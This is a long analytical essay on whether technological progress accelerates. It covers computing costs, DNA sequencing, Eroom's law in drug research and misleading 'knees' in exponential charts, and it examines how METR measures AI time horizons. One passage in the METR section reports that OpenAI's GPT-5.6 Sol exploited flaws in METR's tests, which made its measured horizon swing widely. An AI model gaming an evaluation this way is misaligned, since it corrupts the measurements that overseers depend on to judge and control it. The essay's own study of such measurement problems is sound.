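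Computing's lead over other fast-improving technologies has narrowed somewhat because progress in computing has slowed. Coyle and Hampton found that, on the two benchmarks best suited to modern CPUs, the cost of computation took six to seven years to halve in 2015–2022, about the pace at which solar panels got cheaper between 1980 and 2013. A forecaster who looked only at the spread between rates could count this slowdown as convergence.

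### DNA sequencing and drug development

The claim that fields speed each other up depends on finding trend breaks that better tools from another field can explain.

In biology, the cost of DNA sequencing shows the clearest break in trend. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at roughly $100 million in 2001, $10 million in 2007 and under $10,000 by late 2011. The time the cost took to halve fell from nearly two years to about five months. The faster fall began around 2008, when large sequencing centres switched from reading DNA fragments in small batches to machines that read millions of them at once. Farmer and Lafond's estimates reflect this uneven history, with sequencing's rate of decline varying more from year to year than that of any other of the 66 technologies, by almost as much as its average rate.

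The new sequencing machines needed optics to image the reactions and cheap computing to piece millions of short fragments together, so they are a fair example of one technology helping another. But computing cannot explain the timing, because CPU prices had begun to fall more slowly about three years earlier. The change came from a new way of sequencing that made heavier use of computing.

The faster rate also didn't last. The institute's figure for 2022 was around $500, which implies a halving time of well over two years since 2011, slower than before the break. This looks more like a large one-off gain spread over four years than a permanent increase in the growth rate. The influence also ran mostly from computing to sequencing. Genome researchers have bought a lot of computers, but nothing in the price record suggests that cheap sequencing made computing improve faster.

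Drug development is a much worse case for the claim. US regulators approved over 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Jack Scannell and colleagues documented the decline in 2012 and called it Eroom's law ("Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards). In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses their figures to argue against runaway growth in machine intelligence.

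Drugs per dollar fell 40-fold over five decades, halving about every nine years. Over nearly the same period, 1955 to 2006, Nordhaus's rates imply that a computation became more than ten billion times cheaper. If each doubling of computing power had doubled drug researchers' productivity, that productivity would have doubled some 35 times, but it halved about five times.

Defenders of convergence can reply that drug research was not yet truly digital, and that the benefits are only now arriving. The decline does seem to have stopped. Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020) that approvals per dollar had risen since about 2010, and they partly credited better information about which biological targets to pursue. That is consistent with a delayed benefit from cheap sequencing. But companies also turned towards rare diseases, where smaller trials can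 be enough, and this would raise approvals per dollar even without better tools. The reply also makes the rule about doublings impossible to disprove if a field counts as digital only once it starts to improve quickly.

### Bottlenecks and research effort

Laboratory tools could improve enormously without making new drugs much cheaper, because they affect only part of the cost. Suppose laboratory research accounts for 20% of the cost of a new drug and clinical trials for the other 80%, and that laboratory tools improve by 40% a year while trials stay the same. The number of new drugs per dollar rises by 6% in the first year but by only 0.3% in the tenth. By then laboratory work costs one twenty-ninth of what it did, but the number of drugs per dollar has risen only 24% in total, and that total can never exceed 25%.

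As the fastest-improving part of the process gets cheaper, its share of the total cost shrinks, until the slow part accounts for almost all of it. Exponential growth in an input can therefore produce a brief rise in the output followed by a plateau. The example is a little too pessimistic about drug research, since better laboratory work can also reduce the cost of the slow part by preventing failed trials.

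Nordmann described the same difficulty in medical testing. A "lab on a chip" can take many more measurements from one drop of blood, and some writers expected a second Moore's law to transform diagnosis. He pointed out that doctors already had more physiological data than they could use, and that more would help little without advances in pathology and physiology.

*Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang of how AI affects the stages of programming. AI use increased the number of lines of code more than tenfold, but the number of software releases rose far less, because someone still has to decide what to build, check it and put the pieces together.

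A fixed bottleneck explains why an output stops rising, but not why drugs per dollar fell, which requires something to have become more expensive. Thorstad explains this by saying that researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones cost more to find. In agriculture, research spending in developed countries rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15%.

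The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues treat a field's growth rate as the product of research effort and research productivity, the growth that each unit of effort yields. As Thorstad reports, they found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held through those years because the industry increased its research effort enough to offset the decline.

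An 18-fold rise in effort over 43 years means that effort had to double about every ten years to keep growth steady. If transistor counts doubled every two years, there were between 21 and 22 doublings, and each took about 14% more effort than the one before. If effort had stayed at its 1971 level, and difficulty depended only on how far the technology had come, each doubling would have taken about 14% longer than the last. The industry would have managed ten or eleven doublings by 2014, an improvement of about 1,500-fold instead of three-million-fold.

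In Kurzweil's equations, the rate at which knowledge grows depends on existing knowledge raised to a power of exactly 1, whereas Bloom and colleagues' result suggests a power below 1. Two fields can both grow exponentially for decades because both keep hiring more researchers, even if neither helps the other.

Growth continues despite falling research productivity as long as research effort rises quickly enough, and AI could supply that effort far more cheaply than universities can train people. If so, convergence should now be visible as faster discovery in the fields that have adopted AI.

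### Have language models sped up discovery?

In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR gathered counts and records of discoveries in several fields, with data up to August 2026, and checked whether their slopes had changed. It took January 2026 as the date when an effect of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, might become visible. Most of the series count all discoveries, whether people or AI made them. This is a strength because an AI result doesn't raise the total if people would have found it that year anyway.

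Counts of software vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit, accelerated sharply. The table gives METR's counts for four suppliers. The fourth column shows each 2026 count, scaled to a full year, divided by the 2025 total.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026, up to | Pace relative to 2025 | Marked as AI finds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 18, and perhaps 9 more |
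| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 15 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 26 |

The two largest multiples start from very small numbers. For Firefox and Microsoft, only a small part of the increase is labelled as involving AI, although unlabelled finds may also have involved it. METR suggests that companies' heavy spending on searching for flaws may also explain some of the rise. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million of free use of its Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing them. Less than a year of data is too little to tell whether discovery has moved to a faster growth rate or has jumped once to a higher level.

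The security firm VulnCheck found that the number of recorded security flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited rose by 10%. VulnCheck warned that attackers often exploit flaws months or years after disclosure, so these figures came too early to show whether attacks would grow as quickly as discoveries.

Mathematics is harder to judge because problems differ so much in importance. New combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but a paper may contain very little. METR therefore also used lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. People resolved 13 of the 100 problems on the mathematician Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. Three more results followed by August 2026, two of them from AI.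 At the old rate, three or more in that time would happen by chance about one time in nine, so METR was right to call such evidence weak.

Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and the record of their solutions is longer but no easier to interpret. By METR's rough dating, solutions sped up in 2024 and again in 2026. AI accounts for much of the second rise, but nobody has a good explanation for the first. The mathematician Stephen Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems gained one AI-assisted solution in 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. One solution on such a short list is too little to show a change in rate.

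Brand looked for acceleration across science, using about 70,000 arXiv papers and the server's records for the past 20 years. The number of papers in its AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but in June 2026 he saw little sign of a surge elsewhere. Mathematical papers did not contain more theorems than before. He also had AI models check 4,800 proofs, expecting to find fewer errors if authors were using AI as a proofreader. The error rate in 2025 was, if anything, higher than in earlier years. METR's combinatorics figures suggest that paper counts began to climb quickly soon after his data ended, but they do not contradict his finding about what the papers contained.

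METR was surprised to find no clear change of slope up to August 2026 in any of seven data series on optimisation, the search for faster or more efficient algorithms. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became only 1.4 times faster over four yearly releases. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had contributed five improvements, which made up a small share of the total gain. METR considered several explanations, including that AI companies keep their best algorithms secret.

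## Recognising a knee that the chart has created

METR looked for acceleration by comparing slopes, but popular claims of a knee more often rest on how a curve looks on a chart with a linear scale. Kurzweil wrote of exponential growth that "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative". An exponential curve has no knee, but simple algebra shows where readers will think they see one.

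### Why an exponential has no knee

Multiply an exponential by any constant c, and the result is

c·a·e^(rt) = a·e^(r(t + ln c / r))

The right-hand side is the original curve moved ln c / r years earlier, so stretching an exponential vertically is the same as sliding it sideways. Suppose a company's spending doubles every two years, and an analyst plots it in dollars and judges from the curve's shape that the knee came in 1990. If she plots the spending in cents and keeps the same numbers on the vertical axis, the curve slides 13.3 years to the left, and the same method puts the knee around 1977. The spending is the same in both charts, so the date of the knee depends on how the chart is drawn.

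In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist Theodore Modis drew one exponential at four vertical scales. The knee seems to come at time 70 on the first chart and at time 7 on the last, which magnifies the bottom of the same curve.

### Where the eye sees a bend

The natural candidate for a visible knee is the point where the plotted line turns most sharply. The standard measure of turning is curvature, y″/(1 + y′²)^(3/2), where y′ is the slope and y″ is the rate at which the slope changes. For an exponential, y″ is always r times y′. Writing m for the slope, the curvature is

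r·m / (1 + m²)^(3/2)

The curve bends most sharply where 1 − 2m² = 0, which is where its slope on the page is 1/√2, an angle of about 35 degrees.

On a square chart that covers T years and ends with the curve at the top edge, the plotted slope at a point d years before the right-hand edge is rT·e^(−rd). Setting this equal to 1/√2 gives

d = ln(√2·rT) / r

The starting value a cancels out, so the bend depends only on the growth rate and the number of years on the chart. Its position is measured back from the last date plotted.

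If a quantity has doubled every two years since 1960, r is 0.347. The line seems to turn in 1991 on a chart ending in 2000 (d = 8.6 years) and in 2010 on a chart ending in 2020 (d = 9.8 years), although the growth rate was 41% a year throughout. The 1991 turn looks flat on the second chart because the value that year is only about one twenty-thousandth of the chart's height.

Faster growth puts the apparent bend even closer to the right-hand edge of the chart. A quantity that doubles every seven months, plotted from the start of 2019 to the end of 2026, seems to take off in the autumn of 2024. Anyone who looks for an event in 2024 to explain the take-off will find one, even though the growth rate never changed.

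### Automatic knee-finders

Engineers often use a program called Kneedle to find the point where adding more of some resource stops being worthwhile. *Deep Learning Approach for Knee Point Detection on Noisy Data* (Fok and Ye, 2024) explains that Kneedle smooths the data, rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1, and looks for points unusually far from the diagonal of the resulting square.

Rescaling the data to a square removes the effect of units, since dollars and cents give the same plot. But the first and last data points set the square's edges, so the knee's position now depends on when the data stop. An exponential curve is farthest from the square's diagonal where its plotted slope is 1, about ln(rT)/r years before the end of the data. This is half a doubling time after the point of sharpest curvature. The table gives both dates for the quantity that doubles every two years.

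| Chart | Sharpest visible bend | Kneedle's knee |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1980, square | 1973 | 1974 |
| 1960–2000, square | 1991 | 1992 |
| 1960–2020, square | 2010 | 2011 |
| 1900–2000, square | 1989 | 1990 |
| 1960–2000, twice as wide as tall | 1993 | 1992 |

Fok and Ye define knees on rescaled data so that the result does not depend on units. But rescaling can move the knee, as they show with an S-curve whose knee shifts to the left. The neural network they trained to find knees in noisy data uses the same definition, so its results would still depend on the end date even if it handled noise better.

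Statisticians face the same difficulty when they sort data into groups. They often try different numbers of groups and look for an "elbow", where extra groups stop reducing the error by much. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, tested Kneedle and similar methods on artificial data. With three overlapping groups, Kneedle correctly chose three when the chart went up to 10 groups, but chose five when it went up to 25. It also found four or five groups in evenly scattered data that had none. Schubert argues that once the range includes the right number, extending it must not change the answer.

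To test a knee in a growth curve, a forecaster can delete the last ten years of data and redraw the chart. If the knee moves back by about ten years, the chart created it.

An ordinary scale can also hide a real change. Suppose the quantity doubles every two years until 1990 and every year after that. On a square chart from 1960 to 2000, the line bends by less than one degree in 1990, which is too little to see, and seems to turn in 1995. If the same growth continues and the chart runs to 2020, the line seems to turn in 2014. On a logarithmic scale, the slope doubles in 1990 on both charts, although establishing such a break in noisy data requires a statistical test.

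### The "Countdown to Singularity"

Logarithmic axes usually remove the illusion of a knee, but one of Kurzweil's best-known charts uses two and creates a different illusion. His "Countdown to Singularity" plots milestones in biology and technology, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each one happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next. Two billion years separate the first life from the first complex cells, and 14 years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. The points fall close to a straight line.

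The chart stopped about 30 years before the book appeared. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that inventions on the scale of agriculture or the computer should now be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a line on such a chart, because its time axis cannot go into the future. He said he meant the chart only to show that change had accelerated in the past, and that anyone extending a trend should plot it against ordinary time.

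He is right about the axis, but if the line cannot be extended, it is not evidence that a singularity is near, despite the chart's title. His book also includes a version with ordinary time on the horizontal axis. In that version, nearly all the milestones crowd together at the present instead of forming the straight line that would justify extrapolation.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the broader objection, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium, that a chart of this kind seems to culminate in the present whenever someone draws it. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn one in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800.

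Part of this objection follows from how the axes are defined. The next milestone on a list must already have happened, so the gap after any milestone can't be longer than the time since that milestone. An event 1,000 years ago can be followed by a gap of at most 1,000 years, and an event ten years ago by a gap of at most ten. The longest possible gap therefore shrinks to zero as the milestones approach the present, whatever year the chart is drawn.

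But the axes alone don't produce Kurzweil's sloping line. Twenty milestones spaced evenly over four billion years would each be followed by a gap of about 200 million years, so they would form a flat row. To get the slope, the list must contain about as many milestones from 10 to 100 years ago as from one to ten billion years ago. The dispute is over whether history really followed that pattern or the people who compiled the lists favoured recent events.

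Kelly also mistakenly describes the straight line as exponential growth. On two logarithmic axes, a straight line on which each gap is a fixed fraction of the time remaining until some date represents hyperbolic growth. If the gaps shrank exponentially, the line would level off towards the present. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev analysed a companion series from Kurzweil's book, running from the birth of the galaxy to the decoding of DNA, and found that a hyperbola reaching its limit around 2029 fitted it very closely.

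This correction weakens the Franklin example. If gaps shrank in proportion to the time left before 2029, milestones from thousands of years ago would have looked much the same from 1800, but the most recent ones would have looked different. An event in 1780 was 20 years before 1800 but 249 years before 2029, so the line on Franklin's chart should have levelled off over its last two centuries. It would have stayed straight only if he had filled those centuries with events that later compilers thought too minor to include.

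### Do people remember too many recent events?

*Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions* (2017) examined 30 language editions and found that most of the dates in their accounts of national history came from recent decades, with very few from before 1500. One possible reason is that people know more about the recent past.

Kurzweil responds to this charge by arguing that the line does not depend on his choice of events. He plotted fifteen lists, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and saw the same acceleration in the combined chart. But the Wikipedia editions also agreed closely with one another, and they shared the bias towards recent events. Agreement between lists can therefore rule out the quirks of one compiler, but not a bias that all the compilers share.

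The fifteen lists were also less independent than they look. Modis, whose articles supplied the data, says that one list consisted of his own guesses, that he added the dates to another, and that twelve of the other lists strongly influenced both. Some of the data came from a class assignment that a biology professor posted online. The fifteenth list was an average of thirteen others.

Korotayev thinks bias explains only a small part of the pattern and argues that the acceleration was mostly real. His chapter *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?* (2020) considers the Weber–Fechner law, a finding from psychology that people perceive differences in proportion, so one extra candle is easy to notice beside two but not beside a hundred. Applied to time, the law would lead people to pick events whose ages are spaced at equal ratios, and such a list would follow a hyperbola even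 if nothing had accelerated.

World population supports him to some extent on past acceleration, because it grew roughly hyperbolically for most of recorded history and does not depend on anyone's list of great events. But its growth rate has been falling for more than fifty years, which counts against a culmination now.

Later milestones could in principle settle the matter. In an update twenty years after *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis wrote that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. This is only weak evidence against the trend, because Modis himself decided what counted as a milestone, and someone else might have chosen the smartphone or deep learning. Forecasters need to set a rule for what qualifies before the predicted dates arrive.

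### Thresholds in real units

A better defence of the word "knee" is that smooth growth can have sudden effects when it crosses a threshold. When Kelly republished his essay on Substack, a reader objected that in a phase transition, such as water boiling, the underlying quantity changes continuously while the system's behaviour changes abruptly. Kelly agreed, and wrote that such a transition could come "any day now", whatever the growth curve looked like.

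For this defence to work, the threshold must be set in real units, not by what observers find impressive. Modis considered defining the knee as a level that most observers would call high, but warned that this would introduce bias. People's expectations also affect when they notice growth. *Kurzweil @ Microsoft*, a post about a talk Kurzweil gave there, pointed out that exponential growth at first falls short of a straight-line forecast, so people may dismiss a technology before its growth surprises them. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years reaches 32 after a decade. Someone who expected it to get there in equal yearly steps would predict 16.5 after five years, when the actual value would be only 5.7.

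Cost parity with a rival is a better threshold. Suppose power from a new source costs eight times as much as from an old one, and its cost falls by 10% a year, about the long-run rate for solar panels. If the old source's cost stays the same, the two cost the same after about 20 years. Many buyers may then switch within a short time, even though the new source is still getting cheaper at the same rate. Stretching the chart or adding later years of data doesn't change the date of parity.

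A forecast of when parity arrives has to account for price changes in both technologies. If the old source also gets cheaper, by 4% a year, parity takes 32 years instead of 20. Buyers also reach parity at different times. If the most expensive existing power costs four times as much as the cheapest, 13 years pass between the first buyer reaching parity and the last, and total sales may rise gradually with no sharp turn.

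Crossing a threshold can also change the growth rate itself. Under Wright's law, costs fall faster when production grows faster. If each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20%, and parity brings enough orders to double that total every year instead of every two, costs go from falling about 11% a year to falling 20%. That would be a real knee, and the downward slope on a logarithmic chart of costs would get steeper. Reaching parity does not guarantee this, so the forecaster still has to check that chart for the change in slope.

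Kurzweil's threshold, a $1,000 computer with the calculating power of a human brain, is also in real units, but when it will be reached is uncertain. Washington Monthly put the gap between a $1,000 computer and the brain in 2005 at a factor of about a billion, or 30 doublings. Kurzweil's fitted curve and his estimate for the brain imply a factor of about 200,000, or 18 doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, the two estimates give dates for the threshold 12 years apart, and slower growth would widen the difference.

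The effect of the crossing is also uncertain. Buyers have an immediate reason to switch when a new power source becomes cheaper than the old one, but much less follows from a computer matching a brain's calculating speed, unless speed was the only thing the computer lacked.

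## Choosing what to measure before looking for a bend

Redrawing a chart can create a knee, and so can changing what the vertical axis measures. Tuomi complained that writers kept redefining the quantity behind Moore's law. The problem is worse for AI capability, because researchers can't count it the way engineers count transistors. They have to estimate it from test results, and they keep changing the tests.

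### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR bases each task's length on how long skilled professionals take to complete it. They typically make about four attempts at each task between them, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian note in their study of time horizons that for 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's 2026 suite, too few people succeeded or tried, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. AI models then attempt every task several times.

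For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the chance p of success on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is a logistic curve with the logarithm of task length in place of time. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. The other parameter, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h·(1/4)^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that reproduces METR's data file. Those two figures imply a shallow curve, with a β of about 0.6. The curve predicts success on 91% of 15-minute tasks, 60% of six-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Because it is so shallow, a change of five percentage points in the success rate near 50% changes the horizon by about 40%.

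METR then plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Release dates are used only in this last step, so the earlier steps don't force the growth to look exponential.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

The ECI uses a similar curve without using human task times. Ho and colleagues model the score on a benchmark as 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. The method can compare two models that took different tests through a third model that took both.

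The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every α. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by giving an older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. Epoch AI's published index uses two reference models instead, and neither choice affects the ratio of two slopes.

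The shape of the assumed curve affects how benchmark scores convert into capability. On a benchmark with an α of 1, rises from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88%, and from 88% to 95% each count as one unit of capability. Another S-shaped curve would space those steps differently.

### How a new set of tasks changed the slope

In January 2026 METR revised its task suite, and the measured pace of AI progress rose even though no model had changed. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes how METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which increased the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had human times for only five of these and estimated the rest.

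It then re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The table gives the doubling times and converts each into yearly growth.

| Period fitted | Doubling time, old suite | Growth per year | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6 times | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 4.6 times | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 10 times | 89 days | 17 times |

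Yearly multiples exaggerate the revision. It cut the doubling time since 2024 by less than a fifth but raised the yearly multiple by 70%. Counting doublings per year shows a smaller rise, from 3.4 to 4.1.

Much of the change came from older models. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early estimates makes the trend line steeper, as does raising the later ones. The estimate for the first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for Opus 4.5, released about 32 months later, rose from 289 minutes to 320. A line through those two points has a doubling time of 172 days with the old figures and 151 days with the new ones. Changing only GPT-4's figure gives a doubling time of 155 days.

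The two GPT-4 models date from 2023, so they cannot explain the change in the trend since 2024. GPT-4o, from May 2024, probably helps to explain it. Its horizon fell from about nine minutes under the old setup to five under the new one. Part of that drop came from new software for running the tests, which by itself lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 on the old tasks. METR found that for most models the software mattered much less than the change in tasks.

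The unchanged figure for 2019 onwards offers limited reassurance, because both versions of the trend use the same old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and these early points strongly affect the slope. METR did not re-run those models, which would have needed significant changes to the software that lets models use tools. The revised points also fit a straight line slightly less well. On the old suite, growth since 2024 was 1.8 times as fast as growth over the whole period, compared with 2.2 times on the new suite. A forecaster who had decided to announce a new era once that ratio passed 2 would have done so in January 2026 because the test suite had changed.

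METR believes the new suite is better but draws its tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty, so it measures a slightly different trend. The new doubling time since 2023 falls just inside the old margin of error, which ran from 129 to 211 days. But that margin allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept most of the old ones.

The start date matters more than the suite. Moving it from 2023 to 2024 makes measured growth about 50% faster on either suite, while changing suites makes measured growth since 2023 only 26% faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, reported growth of about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times before 2024. Ten times a year means doubling every 110 days, a rate between the new suite's two figures. Growth may really have sped up in 2024, but comparing a new-suite figure for recent years with an old-suite figure for the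 whole period can't show whether it did.

### How much the modelling assumptions matter

Alexander Barry's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) tested the other steps in the calculation. Barry explained a recent error in METR's fitting program, a penalty that made every curve too shallow. Removing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. He then tried other reasonable modeling choices, focusing on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

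| Change to the method | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use other curves for success against task length | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Adjust for errors in the human task times | Roughly 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Draw a different set of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way |

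Errors in task times push horizons up because the tasks listed as longest have probably been overestimated. Barry found that 80% of individual human attempts came within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates came within a factor of four.

Almost all of the public tasks' effect comes from five machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on four of them. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and Barry thought the scores looked legitimate. Without the public tasks, the model's horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes, about a fifth longer than the 5.9 hours METR gives GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier. With them, it is twice as long as GPT-5.2's, a gap that someone reading the chart could take for a sudden leap.

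The fit can give a model a shorter horizon when its scores improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. When Barry changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length.

Most of these changes lower the estimates for the newest models much more than those for older ones. Errors that hardly affect a long trend can therefore create or erase a recent bend. For example, a 40% cut to the latest model's estimate equals 0.74 of a doubling. A trend that doubles every 131 days rises by 8.4 doublings in three years, so the cut removes about 9% of the rise. The trend rises by only 1.4 doublings in the last six months, so the same cut removes about half of that rise.

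ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, came to a similar conclusion about the long trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). After allowing for uncertain human times and for people who failed the tasks, the analyst found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grows with task length would change it, and the analyst could not rule out such an error. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional.

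In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original research, relayed a colleague's related worry that most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times, so a systematic error in estimating those times could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. The original suite also had few mid-length tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025.

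### The ceiling

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228-task suite. Only five of its tasks take people that long. If a model solved every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite, because a longer horizon would always fit the results better. But the percentage of tasks solved would flatten near 100%. The same results can therefore look like a plateau in raw scores and runaway growth in time horizons.

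METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for February, the month after the revision. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, released that April, measured 17.4 hours, with a margin of error from 8.5 to 55 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested the model's successor, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic.

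Cheating makes long horizons even harder to interpret. According to Metavert, METR gave three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had exploited flaws in the tests. Its horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded attempts with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The highest and lowest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at the 131-day rate. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

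In November 2026 METR published results from a new set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focused on skills that matter for AI research. The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. For instance, when METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

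A suite of longer tasks removes the ceiling, but a forecaster can't just attach its results to the end of the old series. If open-ended tasks are harder for AI than their length suggests, adding them lowers the horizons of new models, and the joined line bends down even if progress hasn't slowed. Forecasters can avoid this by running a good number of older models on the new tasks and comparing slopes within one suite.

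### Does "twice as fast" depend on the scale?

A deeper objection, which better tasks would not answer, is that capability has no natural unit. METR now puts the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 4.9 hours, and that of Opus 4.6 is about seven hours longer. In hours, that single update added more than all previous AI progress combined, but in doublings it added 1.3, compared with more than six between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Both descriptions are arithmetically correct, and no fact about the models makes either one the true size of the step.

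The ratio between two slopes stays the same after a change of scale only if the new scale is a straight-line conversion of the old one, like Celsius to Fahrenheit. If the best model scores 100, 110, 120, 140 and 160 in successive years, progress doubles in speed after the third year. Relabeling those scores as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 keeps every model in the same order but removes the bend. Test results that only rank models therefore can't show that progress has doubled in speed.

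This matters between about 2 and 30 minutes on METR's scale, a range that Nguyen and Fithian found unusually easy to cross. Even if a model improved steadily, growth in its horizon would seem to speed up in that range and then slow down.

The easy stretch cannot explain the recent speed-up, because growth was faster after models had left it. On METR's revised figures, the horizon doubled about every 174 days between the first GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, in February 2025), then every 113 days from there to Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A more likely explanation is that the estimated lengths of long tasks are too high. If they are, and Opus 4.5's horizon is really a third shorter, the later doubling time becomes 149 days, and more than half of the difference disappears.

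Two indices that agree may still share a bias, because test designers face the same pressures. The ECI and the time horizon both seem to speed up in 2024, and Ho and colleagues note that the two results are consistent. Kwa says METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two, and that developers can train models on anything a computer can mark. If designers everywhere moved towards the skills that developers were training, that shift could bend both measures together.

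The problem is clearer when indices share benchmarks, as the ECI and Anthropic's AECI do. Suppose two indices each average ten equally noisy benchmarks and have six in common. Their errors have a correlation of 0.6, so averaging the two indices reduces the random error by only 11%, compared with 29% if they had no benchmarks in common. The number of benchmarks is also partly arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark in two would double its weight in their index.

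The choice of scale is more than a matter of taste, because researchers can test whether a scale predicts results that did not go into it. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to fit a straight line from capability scores to the logarithm of the time horizon, and then predicted the rest. Their scores explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data for the same test. Barry likewise compared success curves by how well they predicted results held back from the fit. Nguyen and Fithian did the same, and their curve, which allows for the easy stretch, did better than METR's.

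I put less weight on these successes because most of the predicted results so far are from more tests of the same kind.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of the ECI.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons converted from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal work. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size would shift the trend line by about five doublings without changing its slope. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolated, which would be a difference in slope. Some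 of the gap may come from the conversion, because METR had not measured these horizons.

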